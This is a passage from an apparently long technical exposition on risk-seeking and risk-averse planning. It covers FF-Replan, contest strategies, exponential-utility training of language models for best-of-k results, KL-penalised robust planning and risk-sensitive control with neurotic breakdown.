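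The two differ in what happens after an optimistic assumption proves wrong. Suppose the route through a corridor is 10 metres long and the way round is 30. If a wall blocks the corridor after 8 metres, the robot travels 46 metres in total: 8 in, 8 back and 30 round. The next day the wall is on its map, so it takes the 30-metre route. If the map has a thousand unknown squares, the robot can make at most a thousand such mistakes.

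The wall could instead be a door that is open one day in ten, at random. A robot that plans like the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan treats "the door is open" as an outcome it can choose, so it goes to look every morning. Its average route is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 46 = 42.4 metres. This doesn't improve over a year, because FF-Replan determinises the problem once, before it starts, and never revises the determinisation. Yoon and colleagues mention adapting it during execution as a possible improvement.

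Learning programs need the same distinction. One common way to explore, *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, is to assume that each action is as good as the evidence still allows. Heger's learner did this in a simple way by starting with costs of zero. For an action that has succeeded k times in n attempts, a standard statistical bound gives an optimistic success rate of

```
k/n  +  √( ln 20 / 2n )
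```

which is at least as high as the true rate with 95 percent confidence. After 100 attempts with the gripper that works one time in ten, the estimate would typically be about 0.22, and after 10,000 attempts about 0.11. A learner that began by expecting the gripper to work therefore soon prefers paint. The max-max planner still expects success on attempt 10,001.

The learner is optimistic about the gripper's success rate, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, so every attempt provides evidence about it. The max-max planner, while optimistic about the same gripper, is optimistic about its next outcome. Earlier outcomes can't correct that optimism because the next one is a new draw.

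Some problems fall in between. In Fileworld, the agent has thirty files to put in five folders, and it learns which folder a file belongs in only when it looks the file up. The answer is random but then stays fixed, so a replanner does learn from it. Fetching a folder costs 100 and filing a file costs 1. The best plan looks up all the files first and then fetches each folder at most once, for a total cost of at most 530. A max-max planner expects all the files to belong in one folder, at a cost of 130 whatever order it works in, so it has no reason to look them all up first. If it handles the files one at a time, each lookup corrects any wrong guess, but it has to change folders after about four files in five, and the total averages about 2,450.

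Optimism about facts also requires that the agent survive being wrong. A robot that assumes an unseen square is safe to cross may fall if the square is a staircase. Optimism about random outcomes does little harm if a bad outcome leaves the agent roughly where it was and trying again is still the best action. This was true of most of the problems FF-Replan won on.

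## When only the best attempt counts: contests and the search for new solutions

FF-Replan did best where a failed gamble did little harm. Risk seeking can also make sense where failure has serious consequences, if a good result is worth no more than a bad one unless it is the best. Koenig and Simmons give the example of the annual robot competition run by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, in which each robot has to complete a task, such as finding the coffee pot, as fast as it can. The designer wants to win and doesn't care whether a losing robot comes second or last. Koenig and Simmons think the robot should take chances if it is not much faster than its rivals, or even a bit slower.

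### Beating a rival's time

Suppose a steady robot takes ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one minute, and a variable robot takes eleven minutes on average, with a standard deviation of four. If both times follow a normal distribution, the robots have the following chances of beating a rival:

| Rival's time in minutes | Steady robot wins | Variable robot wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 23% |
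| 9 | 16% | 31% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 12 | 98% | 60% |

The variable robot is slower on average, but it is more likely to win if the rival takes less than 9 minutes and 40 seconds. The number of rivals matters too, because the winner has to beat the fastest of them. Against ten rivals that are each as good as the steady robot, the steady robot wins one time in eleven, while the variable robot wins more than one time in four.

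Exponential utility exactly fits a race against a rival that has the same chance of finishing in the next minute however long it has been running. A risk-seeking agent plans as if it were a machine that breaks down with probability 1 − 1/γ in every minute. If we replace the breakdown with the rival finishing, an agent that takes t minutes wins with probability γ^(−t). A larger γ then means a faster rival. For most robots, however, the chance of finishing in the next minute depends on how long they have been running.

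The four plans for the blocks world show how much a fixed finishing time affects the choice of plan. Plan A always takes six minutes, while the other three are slower on average but can take as little as three or four minutes.

| Rival's time in minutes | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 4.5 | 0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| 5.5 | 0% | 19.0% | 14.7% | 5.2% |
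| 6.5 | 100% | 27.1% | 17.3% | 8.1% |

Each of the four plans is the best one against one of these rivals, including plan B, which isn't the best for an agent with exponential utility at any γ. A max-max planner chooses C or D against every rival, because only those two can finish in three minutes. Against the slowest rival, it gives up a certain win for at most a 17 percent chance of winning.

### Taking risks only when behind

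An ice hockey team that is losing near the end of a game often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes it more likely to lose by two goals, but also more likely to equalise. Kane and Simmons (2012), in *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds*, use this example to introduce agents that try to maximise the probability that their total reward exceeds a threshold, such as a rival's score. A team that played without a goalkeeper from the start would probably lose most of its games, so the agent has to change its attitude to risk as it goes along.

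An agent races a rival over three legs. On each leg, the agent can choose a road that always takes five minutes or a shortcut that takes three or eight minutes with equal probability. The rival needs 14.5 minutes in total. If the agent always chooses the road, it needs 15 minutes and loses. If it always chooses the shortcut, it wins when the shortcut takes three minutes on at least two legs, which has a probability of 50 percent.

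A better agent takes the shortcut first, then chooses its route based on the time used. If the first leg took three minutes, it takes the road twice and wins in 13. If the first leg took eight, it takes the shortcut twice more and wins if both take three minutes. Its chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5 percent. No agent with exponential utility can plan this way, because its choices don't depend on the time it has already used.

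An exact planner for this objective has to include the reward earned so far in the state, which can make the number of states enormous. Kane and Simmons instead prepare several plans in advance, each for a different γ, using Koenig and Simmons's method. They simulate each plan many times to estimate how much more reward it will earn from each state and how much this varies. During execution, the agent calculates how much more reward it needs to exceed the threshold and looks up which plan is most likely to earn that. It takes one step of this plan, then checks again.

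In the race, this method achieves the full 62.5 percent with just two plans, "always road" and "always shortcut". At the start, it estimates its chance at only 50 percent, because it calculates as if the agent would never switch plans.

Kane and Simmons tested the method on a pizza delivery problem and on the video game *Super Mario Bros*. The pizza driver crosses a ten-by-ten grid. An ordinary move costs 6 and works 80 percent of the time. A risky move costs 2 and has a 9 percent chance of advancing one square and a 7 percent chance of advancing two; otherwise it achieves nothing. On average, ordinary moves cost 7.5 per square and risky ones about 8.7. In the video game, Mario tends to stay longer under the riskier plans to collect every coin or defeat every monster, which can earn more points but also gives him more chances to die.

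| Test | Threshold | Risk-neutral plan succeeds | Switching succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | −100 | 69% | 78% |
| Pizza delivery | −88.5 | 37% | 62% |
| Mario, simplified model | 30 | 77% | 81% |
| Mario, simplified model | 100 | 8% | 26% |
| Mario, actual game | 30 | 16% | 18% |

The gains are large at the higher thresholds in the pizza problem and the simplified model of Mario, where the risk-neutral plan usually fails. In the actual game, switching won only 17 more games out of 1,000, which could be due to chance, and it made no difference at a threshold of 80. The agent's model of the game was only approximate.

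Kane and Simmons did not test an agent that follows the risky plan throughout, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the gain comes from switching and how much an agent would get by always taking risks. For the pizza problem, they also computed an exact plan by including the reward so far in the state. This increased the number of states from 200 to 30,000, and the computation took about 18 hours, compared with minutes for their own method, but the exact plan did not do significantly better. Under the exact plan, the driver made more risky moves when approaching the limit and returned to ordinary ones after passing it.

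### Keeping the best of many attempts

If a robot in a race got a hundred runs instead of one, and the judges counted only the fastest, the max-max planner's assumption would be much closer to the truth. Plan D has a 1 percent chance of taking three minutes on any one run, but the best of 100 runs takes three minutes with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. With 500 runs, the probability is 99 percent.

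People often have a language model write many proofs or programs, score them with a checker, and keep the best. Researchers measure success with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, or *max@k*, the average score of the best of k answers. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, point out that the usual training maximises the average score of a single answer, so it is risk-neutral while the test is risk-seeking. In their example, one model averages 6 points and another 5, but the best of two answers averages 6 for the first and 7.5 for the second. This happens, for instance, if the first model always scores 6 and the second scores 0 or 10 with equal probability.

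The 1993 planner chooses a plan for a single execution, and seeking risk doesn't make a lucky outcome any more likely. Paying for a thousand attempts does, but this works only if a checker can recognise the best attempt and the failed ones do no harm beyond using computation. It wouldn't work for someone stuck on a roof, because a failed attempt to climb down could injure them.

If the attempts come one after another, the agent can again do better by adjusting its risk to the results so far. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) gives an example with two attempts. A safe action usually scores 0.5 but occasionally fails and scores 0, while a risky action scores 1 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise. If the safe action fails one time in ten, taking one safe and one risky action regardless of the first result gives an average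 best score of 0.588. An agent that starts with the safe action, then takes the risky one if the first attempt succeeded and repeats the safe one if it failed, averages 0.608.

This agent takes a risk when it is ahead, unlike a hockey team, which does so when it is behind. The agent can do this because a bad second attempt can't reduce its best score so far. Poiani and colleagues prove that, to make this choice, the agent needs to remember only the best score from earlier attempts and the reward so far in the current one.

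### An exponential objective for language models

Researchers trained programs for the best case before applying the idea to language models. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) describes a program that searches for formulas to fit data. It uses a "risk-seeking policy gradient", which aims to improve only the top fraction of the program's attempts. In one comparison, this training found a better formula than ordinary training did, although its average attempt was worse.

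Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use exponential utility instead. For each question, they maximise

```
(1/θ) · ln E[ e^(θr) ]
```

where r is the reward of an answer and θ, which they call β, equals ln γ. This is the certainty equivalent of Koenig and Simmons's planner, so it approaches the average reward as θ goes to zero and the best possible reward as θ goes to infinity.

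During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question. The training method then makes each answer more or less likely according to its weight:

```
weight of an answer  =  (1/θ) · [ e^(θr) / (average of e^(θr) over the group)  −  1 ]
```

Suppose only one of 16 answers is correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight of the correct answer is then:

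| θ | 0 (average) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.94 | 2.14 | 2.89 | 1.86 | 0.94 |

The weight first rises because a rare success counts for more. It then falls because the fraction in the formula can't exceed 16, while the factor 1/θ keeps shrinking. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple choice among several actions. If θ is large enough, a training step always makes the best action more likely, but beyond some point a larger θ makes the improvement smaller. Ordinary training, by contrast, can make the best action less likely if another action is also better than average.

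They demonstrate this with a choice among 100 actions. The best has a reward of 1.0, but the learner starts out strongly preferring a group of actions around one with a reward of 0.6. It stays with that group when θ is below 4 and finds the best action when θ is 4 or above. A language model similarly starts this training with a strong preference for certain kinds of answers.

The exponential also gives more weight to hard questions. At θ = 2, a question with one correct answer in 16 has five times the total weight of one with 15 correct answers in 16. In ordinary training, the two have the same weight.

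Jiang and colleagues trained several models on mathematics problems and tested them on six sets of competition-style questions. The table shows the percentage of questions solved in one attempt and in 32 attempts, for their method and for GRPO, a common method that maximises the average reward.

| Model | Untrained, 1 / 32 | GRPO, 1 / 32 | Exponential, 1 / 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
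| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

With a fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO raised the success rate with one answer per question from 9.9 to 11.8 percent but lowered it with 32 answers from 27.9 to 21.0 percent. The exponential objective did better than GRPO there, but still didn't beat the untrained model with many answers per question. Some methods that directly optimise pass@k matched or exceeded the exponential objective's results with 32 answers, though they did somewhat worse with one.

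Jiang and colleagues recommend θ = 2, which is far from the extreme. When successes are rare, a given θ has about the same effect as planning for (e^θ − 1)/θ attempts, which is about 3 at θ = 2, 13 at θ = 4 and 370 at θ = 8. A model that will get 32 attempts would need a θ of about 5, but θ = 2 also improved the model's answers when it had only one attempt.

### One great solution

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) go further and train a model on a single unsolved problem to find one solution better than any known. The model can be poor on average, since nobody will use it afterwards. Their method, *TTT-Discover*, generates 512 attempts at each of 50 steps and costs about $500 per problem. Their "entropic utility objective" is the same exponential formula without the factor 1/θ. The factor doesn't affect which policy is best for a given θ, but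 without it the formula's value doesn't approach the best reward as θ grows.

They found it hard to choose a fixed θ. A large value made training unstable early on, and a small one had too little effect later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. They therefore set θ separately for each group of attempts, raising it until the weights e^(θr) were as uneven as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally and the other half had none. If the differences in reward shrink by a factor of a hundred, θ grows by the same factor.

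TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about dividing whole numbers into two sets, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote programs that would have won two past programming contests, one with 567,062 points against 566,997 for the best human. It did not set records on some other problems, including an inequality where its bound of 0.959 fell short of the known 0.961.

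One task was to write a *kernel*, a small program for a graphics chip, that runs as fast as possible. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used this task to test how much each part of the method contributes. The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Attempts start from | Fastest kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, varying θ | earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Exponential, θ = 2 | earlier solutions | 1,484 |
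| Average reward | earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training | earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Exponential, varying θ | scratch | 5,274 |
| No training | scratch | 5,352 |

The exponential objective made a large difference, but only when the model could build on its earlier solutions. The rule for choosing which solution to build on is also optimistic, since it rates each solution by the best result that has come from it so far, not the average.

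### Attempts that are too alike

More attempts help only if they differ. A thousand attempts at a proof will all fail if they use the same unworkable approach. The exponential objective rewards each attempt only for its own score, not for trying something new, so it can make the model concentrate on whatever currently scores best.

Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, measured the variety of TTT-Discover's solutions by sorting them into families of similar algorithms. After a few rounds, the variety had fallen to 0.65 bits, or about 1.6 equally common families. They then trained five slightly different versions of the model together and gave a bonus to attempts on which the versions disagreed. This kept the variety at 1.42 bits, or about 2.7 families, and improved the best solution on three of four problems. But the runs were short and used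 a small model, with only 64 attempts per round.

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept the exponential objective and added a curiosity bonus. A second network learns to predict how the model's internal state changes from word to word, and the model earns the bonus for unlikely words that make this prediction fail. Averaged over three runs, the best solutions improved on five of six mathematical problems and equalled the best known result on the sixth. The programs also varied more in structure, though Feng and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the ideas behind them were more varied or that the variety caused the improvement.

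## Giving the opponent a budget: risk-sensitive control and robust planning

A risk-averse planner with a moderate θ, like the risk-seeking training methods for language models, stops well short of the extreme. It chooses the same plan as an agent whose opponent can change the probabilities but incurs a penalty for doing so. This puts it between planning for the average case, which takes the probabilities as given, and planning for the worst case, which assumes that nature can pick any outcome.

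### The price of changing the odds

The price depends on how far the altered probabilities are from the true ones. The measure of this distance is *relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcome i has true probability p_i and altered probability q_i, it is

```
KL(q‖p)  =  Σ_i  q_i · ln( q_i / p_i )
```

The relative entropy is zero if nature leaves the probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise. Making an outcome of probability p certain gives a relative entropy of ln(1/p), which is 2.3 for a chance of one in ten and 13.8 for a chance of one in a million. Giving any positive probability to an impossible outcome makes the relative entropy infinite.

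Here it is easier to count costs than rewards, so C is a cost and lower values are better. For an agent with exponential utility and risk aversion of strength θ,

```
(1/θ) · ln E_p[ e^(θC) ]   =   max_q  { E_q[C]  −  (1/θ) · KL(q‖p) }
```

The left side is the agent's certainty equivalent, written as a cost. On the right, nature chooses q to make the average cost high, but pays 1/θ for each unit of relative entropy. The proof compares an arbitrary q with one particular choice, q\*:

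```
Let  Z = E_p[ e^(θC) ]   and   q*_i = p_i · e^(θc_i) / Z.   Then

KL(q‖q*)  =  KL(q‖p)  −  θ · E_q[C]  +  ln Z   ≥   0

so   (1/θ) · ln Z   ≥   E_q[C]  −  (1/θ) · KL(q‖p),   with equality if q = q*
```

Nature's best choice is therefore to multiply each probability by e^(θc) and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

If the cost is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, then at θ = 0.5 nature multiplies 0.1 by e^5 ≈ 148.4, which gives 14.84, and leaves 0.9 unchanged. After rescaling, the bad outcome has probability 14.84/15.74 ≈ 0.943.

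| θ | Altered probability | Altered average cost | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.232 | 2.32 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.943 | 9.43 | 3.92 | 5.51 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 10.00 | 2.30 | 7.70 |
| 5 | almost 1 | 10.00 | 0.46 | 9.54 |
| 50 | almost 1 | 10.00 | 0.05 | 9.95 |

When θ is 1 or more, nature makes the bad outcome practically certain and incurs a penalty of about ln 10 / θ. This penalty approaches zero as θ grows, so in the limit nature can pick any possible outcome, and the planner is doing max-min planning. Nature still can't pick impossible outcomes, because their penalty is infinite at every θ.

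The same penalty appeared as |ln p| / |ln γ| in the proof of the limits for planners. In the example there, a gamble had a cost of 20 with probability one in a million and a cost of 3 otherwise, and the agent with γ = 0.1 valued it at −14. Nature makes the cost of 20 certain but incurs a penalty of 6, which leaves 20 − 6 = 14.

A risk-seeking agent has a friend who also has to pay:

```
−(1/θ) · ln E_p[ e^(−θC) ]   =   min_q  { E_q[C]  +  (1/θ) · KL(q‖p) }
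```

With the same gamble and θ = 0.5, the friend lowers the probability of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.0007. The value is 0.21, compared with an average cost of 1, and nearly all of the 0.21 is penalty.

Given the identity, another possible explanation for a cautious agent's choices is that it cares only about averages but suspects that its probabilities are somewhat wrong.

### Paying at every step

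*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) extended the identity to plans with a fixed number of steps. Nature alters the transition probabilities in each state the agent reaches and incurs a penalty each time. The paper gives this penalty as the relative entropy multiplied by the risk parameter, but by the paper's own definitions the relative entropy must be divided by the parameter. Multiplying would give nature less freedom against a more risk-averse agent, when it should have more.

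In the two-block stacking problem, where the agent retries until it succeeds, nature's best choice is to divide the gripper's failure probability p by γ. With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the gripper fails 80 percent of the time, and the average time rises from 1.67 to 5 minutes. Subtracting nature's penalty of 2.42 minutes for this change leaves a value of 2.58 minutes, which matches the direct calculation.

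The penalty also explains why the value becomes infinite. Each further failure adds one minute but incurs a penalty of ln(1/p)/θ for nature. If p is above γ, that penalty is less than a minute, so nature gains by making the gripper fail forever.

### Controllers for noisy systems

Control engineers studied hostile and friendly natures well before Koenig and Simmons did. Witsenhausen (1966), in the MIT report *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems*, treated the worst case without probabilities. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems*, considered a system that a disturbance of limited size can push off course. The controller measures the system's state only at fixed times. Each control law has a *guaranteed performance*, the highest cost that any permitted disturbance can cause, and the engineer looks for the law that minimizes it.

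In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973) also assumed only that the unknown quantities lie in given sets. They turned the problem into a sequence of minimax choices and suggested solving it by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. Jacobson's *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (1973), the next paper in the same journal issue, started from known probabilities instead.

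Jacobson modified a standard control problem in which the system is linear, the noise is normally distributed and the cost is quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples its cost. In the standard version, the best controller acts as if there were no noise, which is called *certainty equivalence* (unrelated to the certainty equivalent of a gamble). Jacobson replaced the average cost with the average of an exponential function of the cost. The best controller is still linear, but it now depends on how strong the noise is. Jacobson also showed that the same controllers solve two games with no randomness, one with a cooperative second player and one with an opponent.

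Whittle (1981) generalised this work. He proved that a modified form of certainty equivalence still holds, and that the controller can estimate the system's state with a version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for noisy measurements. Whittle's readers usually describe the risk parameter as a degree of optimism or pessimism. Richard Weber's post for his Cambridge course, *risk sensitive optimal control 12* (2013), applies these terms to someone who has to spend their savings over a lifetime of unknown length. The pessimist worries about running out of money if they live long and about having spent too little if they die early.

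*Risk Sensitive Utility* (2025), a set of lecture notes based on Whittle's *Risk Sensitivity, a Strangely Pervasive Concept* (2002), has a one-step example. An object is a distance x from its target. The controller pushes it by u towards the target, and noise w, which is zero on average, then moves it again. If effort and error count equally, the cost is half of u² + (x − u + w)². With a noise variance of 1, the game between the controller and nature is

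```
min_u  max_w   ½ · [ u²  +  (x − u + w)²  −  w²/θ ]

solution:   u = x / (2 − θ),     w = θ · u
```

The last term in the brackets is nature's price for shifting the average of the noise. A negative θ stands for a risk-seeking controller, for which nature minimises too. For an object 3 cm from its target, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the results are:

| Controller | θ | Push | Disturbance it plans for |
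|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | −0.5 | 1.2 cm | 0.6 cm towards the target |
| Risk-neutral | 0 | 1.5 cm | none |
| Pessimist | 0.5 | 2.0 cm | 1.0 cm away from the target |

The optimist uses less effort because it expects nature to do part of the work, and the pessimist uses more because it expects nature to interfere. The notes call this imaginary second player the "phantom other".

### Neurotic breakdown

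A controller of this type can't become arbitrarily pessimistic. Take a normally distributed error w with variance σ² and a cost of w². The average that the risk-averse controller needs is

```
E[ e^(θw²) ]  =  1/(σ√(2π)) · ∫ exp( θw² − w²/(2σ²) ) dw

              =  1 / √(1 − 2θσ²)        if θ is below 1/(2σ²)
              =  ∞                      otherwise
```

The probability density of an error w falls as exp(−w²/(2σ²)), while the harm the agent assigns to it grows as exp(θw²). Below the critical θ, the product of the two has the shape of a normal distribution with a larger variance, σ²/(1 − 2θσ²), and the integral is finite. At the critical θ the product is constant, and above it the product grows with the size of the error.

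Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ gives the certainty equivalent, −ln(1 − 2θσ²)/(2θ). For σ = 1, the values are:

| θ | Variance that nature chooses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.01 |
| 0.49 | 50 | 3.99 |
| 0.499 | 500 | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | infinite | ∞ |

Control theorists call this *neurotic breakdown*. According to Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, every policy has an infinite cost beyond the critical value, so the controller can't rank its options, just as the agent with two bad grippers couldn't. The optimistic counterpart, *euphoria*, can occur if the cost function includes quadratic rewards.

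In the example of the object and its target, the cost is half the squared error, so breakdown occurs at θ = 1 instead of 0.5. As θ approaches 1, the push approaches the full distance x, which cancels the whole error regardless of the effort required. The average is already infinite at θ = 1, although the lecture notes give a critical value of 2, where the formula for u becomes infinite.

Breakdown can occur only if the cost has no maximum. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, and neither does the number of times a gripper can fail. Witsenhausen's disturbances are bounded, so the worst case is finite, as it is for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps. In the late 1990s, Stefano Coraluppi and Steven Marcus showed that control of such processes becomes minimax control in the limit of large risk aversion. They also considered criteria that combine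 the worst case with the average.

Even well before breakdown, more caution may bring little benefit. The Stanford slides compare three controllers for a chain of linked components:

| θ used by the controller | Average cost | Standard deviation | Certainty equivalent at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.06 |
| 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

Going from 0 to 1.25 reduces the standard deviation by 8 percent and raises the average cost by 5 percent. Going from 1.25 to 2 raises the average cost by at least another 15 percent but reduces the standard deviation by only 2 percent.

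### A fixed budget

A designer can give nature a budget, a limit on the relative entropy, instead of penalizing it for every change. Nature can then make any change within that limit. Economists use this idea for decision makers who don't fully trust their own models. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robustness* describes someone who knows only that the true model is one of many surrounding their own, and who wants a rule that works well enough whichever it is. Kasa, following the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, imagines an "evil agent" whose budget allows only models that could plausibly have produced the observed data. This bases the budget on evidence, since more data rule out more models.

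The criterion EVaR, which Su and colleagues used to avoid infinite values, also amounts to a fixed budget. In terms of costs,

```
max { E_q[C]  :  KL(q‖p) ≤ ln(1/α) }   =   min_θ { certainty equivalent at θ  +  ln(1/α)/θ }
```

With this budget, nature can make any event certain if its probability is at least α. In the example with a cost of 10 and a probability of 0.1, the value is 10 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, nature can raise the probability only to about 0.58, so the value is 5.8.

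*Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proposed the same formula for planning. It proved that the probability of the actual cost reaching or exceeding the calculated value is at most α, which makes α easier to choose than θ. In one test, a traveller flies from Shreveport in Louisiana to Rafael Hernández Airport in Puerto Rico for an important meeting. The route with the shortest average time takes 12 hours and 21 minutes, but has an 8 percent chance of taking 22 hours. A more cautious plan takes less than 16 hours and 19 minutes with 99 percent probability.

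They also planned routes through a grid with traps, for values of α from 1 down to 10^−10. The route changed several times as α fell, and each change made sense as a step towards caution. At α = 0, which is max-min planning, the agent moved at random. Every action could lead to a trap, so all actions had the same worst case and the planner could not rank them.

Limits other than relative entropy are possible. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) studies *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst fraction α of executions. It shows that this equals the average cost under the worst modelling errors when nature may multiply the probability of any execution by at most 1/α. At α = 0.5, nature can raise a probability of 0.1 only to 0.2, so the 0.1 chance of a cost of 10 is valued at 2.

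The same limit is much looser if it applies to each step separately, as in one of the models Osogami analysed. In the ten-step plan where each step fails one time in ten, all ten steps fail once in ten billion executions. If nature may double the probability of any whole execution, this rises to once in five billion. If nature may double the failure probability at every step, it rises to about once in ten million.

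### A set of possible models

Many planners don't have one model with a margin of error but several models that could each be right. In a *robust Markov decision process*, nature picks the transition probabilities from a given set P(s,a), and chance then picks the outcome. In terms of rewards, the value of a state is

```
V(s)  =  max_a   min_{p in P(s,a)}   Σ_s′  p(s′) · [ r(s,a,s′) + V(s′) ]
```

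This equation reduces to the average-case equation if the set contains a single model, and to the worst-case equation if it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, because nature can then make the worst outcome certain. Garud Iyengar published an influential treatment of this problem in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Both include methods for solving it by working backwards.

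In the tower problem, a planner that averages moves the white block if the gripper works more than one time in three. Suppose tests show that the gripper works between 40 and 60 percent of the time. A robust planner assumes 40 percent and moves the block, since moving is then worth −2.8 and painting −3. If the range were 30 to 60 percent, it would paint, since moving would be worth −3.1. Unlike a max-min planner, it accepts the risk of a drop and guards only against misjudging how often drops happen.

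*RASR* (2022) stresses the difference between risk from chance and risk from uncertainty about the model, and notes that model uncertainty often comes from limited or noisy data. "Soft-robust" methods weight the plausible models by how likely each is to be right. According to *RASR*, existing soft-robust methods were risk-averse about errors in the model but risk-neutral about chance.

The equation above lets nature pick a new model at every step, even if the real one never changes. Suppose a robot must run two motors, one after the other, and one of them is worn out, but the planner doesn't know which. A good motor works nine times in ten and a worn one half the time. The robot's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent either way. But a robust planner that works backwards assumes a worn motor at each step and arrives at 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. Its plan can therefore be too cautious even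 if every model in the set is realistic.

Osogami also notes that researchers often find robust plans too conservative, and that the best plan is very hard to compute for some sets of models. He sees the link with risk aversion as a way to avoid both difficulties, because a planner with exponential utility can solve the corresponding robust problem efficiently.

In *Q-Learning Under Finite Model Uncertainty*, Sester and Decker (2026) let the designer list the models to guard against. Their version of Q-learning needs a simulator for each model on the list. It estimates how good each action is under every model and learns from the worst estimate. They prove that the learned values converge to the correct ones.

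They argue that the more common approach, which allows every model within some distance of a reference model, causes excessive caution because it includes many unintended intermediate models. In one of their examples, an agent bets on a coin that may be fair or moderately biased. Intermediate models can't fully explain the caution, though. If the chance of heads is either 50 or 60 percent, adding 55 percent as a possibility can't lower a bet's worst-case average payoff, because the average payoff at 55 percent lies between the other two. But a range around a fair coin that includes 60 percent normally also includes 40 percent, which does lower the worst-case average payoff of a bet on heads.

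### Learning and large risk aversion

A more risk-averse agent needs more data to learn its model. In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) calculate how many simulated outcomes are enough to learn nearly correct values. They consider a large family of criteria, including exponential utility, applied at each step to the value of what comes next.

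For exponential utility, their bound grows with the square of (e^(θH) − 1)/θ, where H = 1/(1−β) is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. With β = 0.9, H is 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound is then 3 times the risk-neutral bound at θ = 0.1, about 870 times at θ = 0.5 and almost 5 million times at θ = 1. These are upper limits, so the algorithm might need less.

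Mortensen and Talebi also prove that no such guarantee is possible for criteria whose utility function assigns minus infinity to some finite losses. The pure worst case is one of these, because it corresponds to a utility of zero for any gain and minus infinity for any loss. Like Heger's learner, an algorithm for this criterion can always miss a disaster that is rare enough.

In *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, Wang and Delage (2025) study tasks that never end, such as controlling a network or maintaining machines. Their agent minimises the long-run average of a risk-adjusted cost. The risk measures they allow include the *expectile*, whose parameter τ ranges from 0 to 1. The expectile equals the lowest possible cost at τ = 0, the average cost at 0.5 and the highest possible cost at 1.

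For a single gamble, Neuneier and Mihatsch's learning rule converges to this value, with τ = (1+κ)/2. The value also corresponds to a budget that lets nature change the odds between two outcomes by a factor of at most τ/(1−τ).

Wang and Delage prove that their planning method and one of their two versions of Q-learning converge. The other version, which can learn from data gathered under a different policy, also converged in their experiments, but they have no proof. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (2025) adds exploration to Jacobson's problem, so that a controller can try out actions to learn about the system.

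### Inspecting tanks under water

*Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* shows how engineers can use risk aversion without settling on one value of γ. An underwater robot has to inspect tanks on the seabed. The planner draws values of γ at random between 0.4 and 1 and finds a plan for each. A detailed simulator then runs every plan several times with varying currents and visibility, and the engineers compare the plans' average times and how much each plan's times vary.

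The lower limit of γ = 0.4 is meant to give a wide choice of plans while keeping their average performance acceptable. At this limit, nature would incur a penalty of about 7.5 units of cost for making a one-in-a-thousand accident certain, so such an accident has little influence on the plan unless its cost is about that high or higher. At γ = 0, the accident would determine the plan even if its cost were only slightly higher than that of the alternatives.

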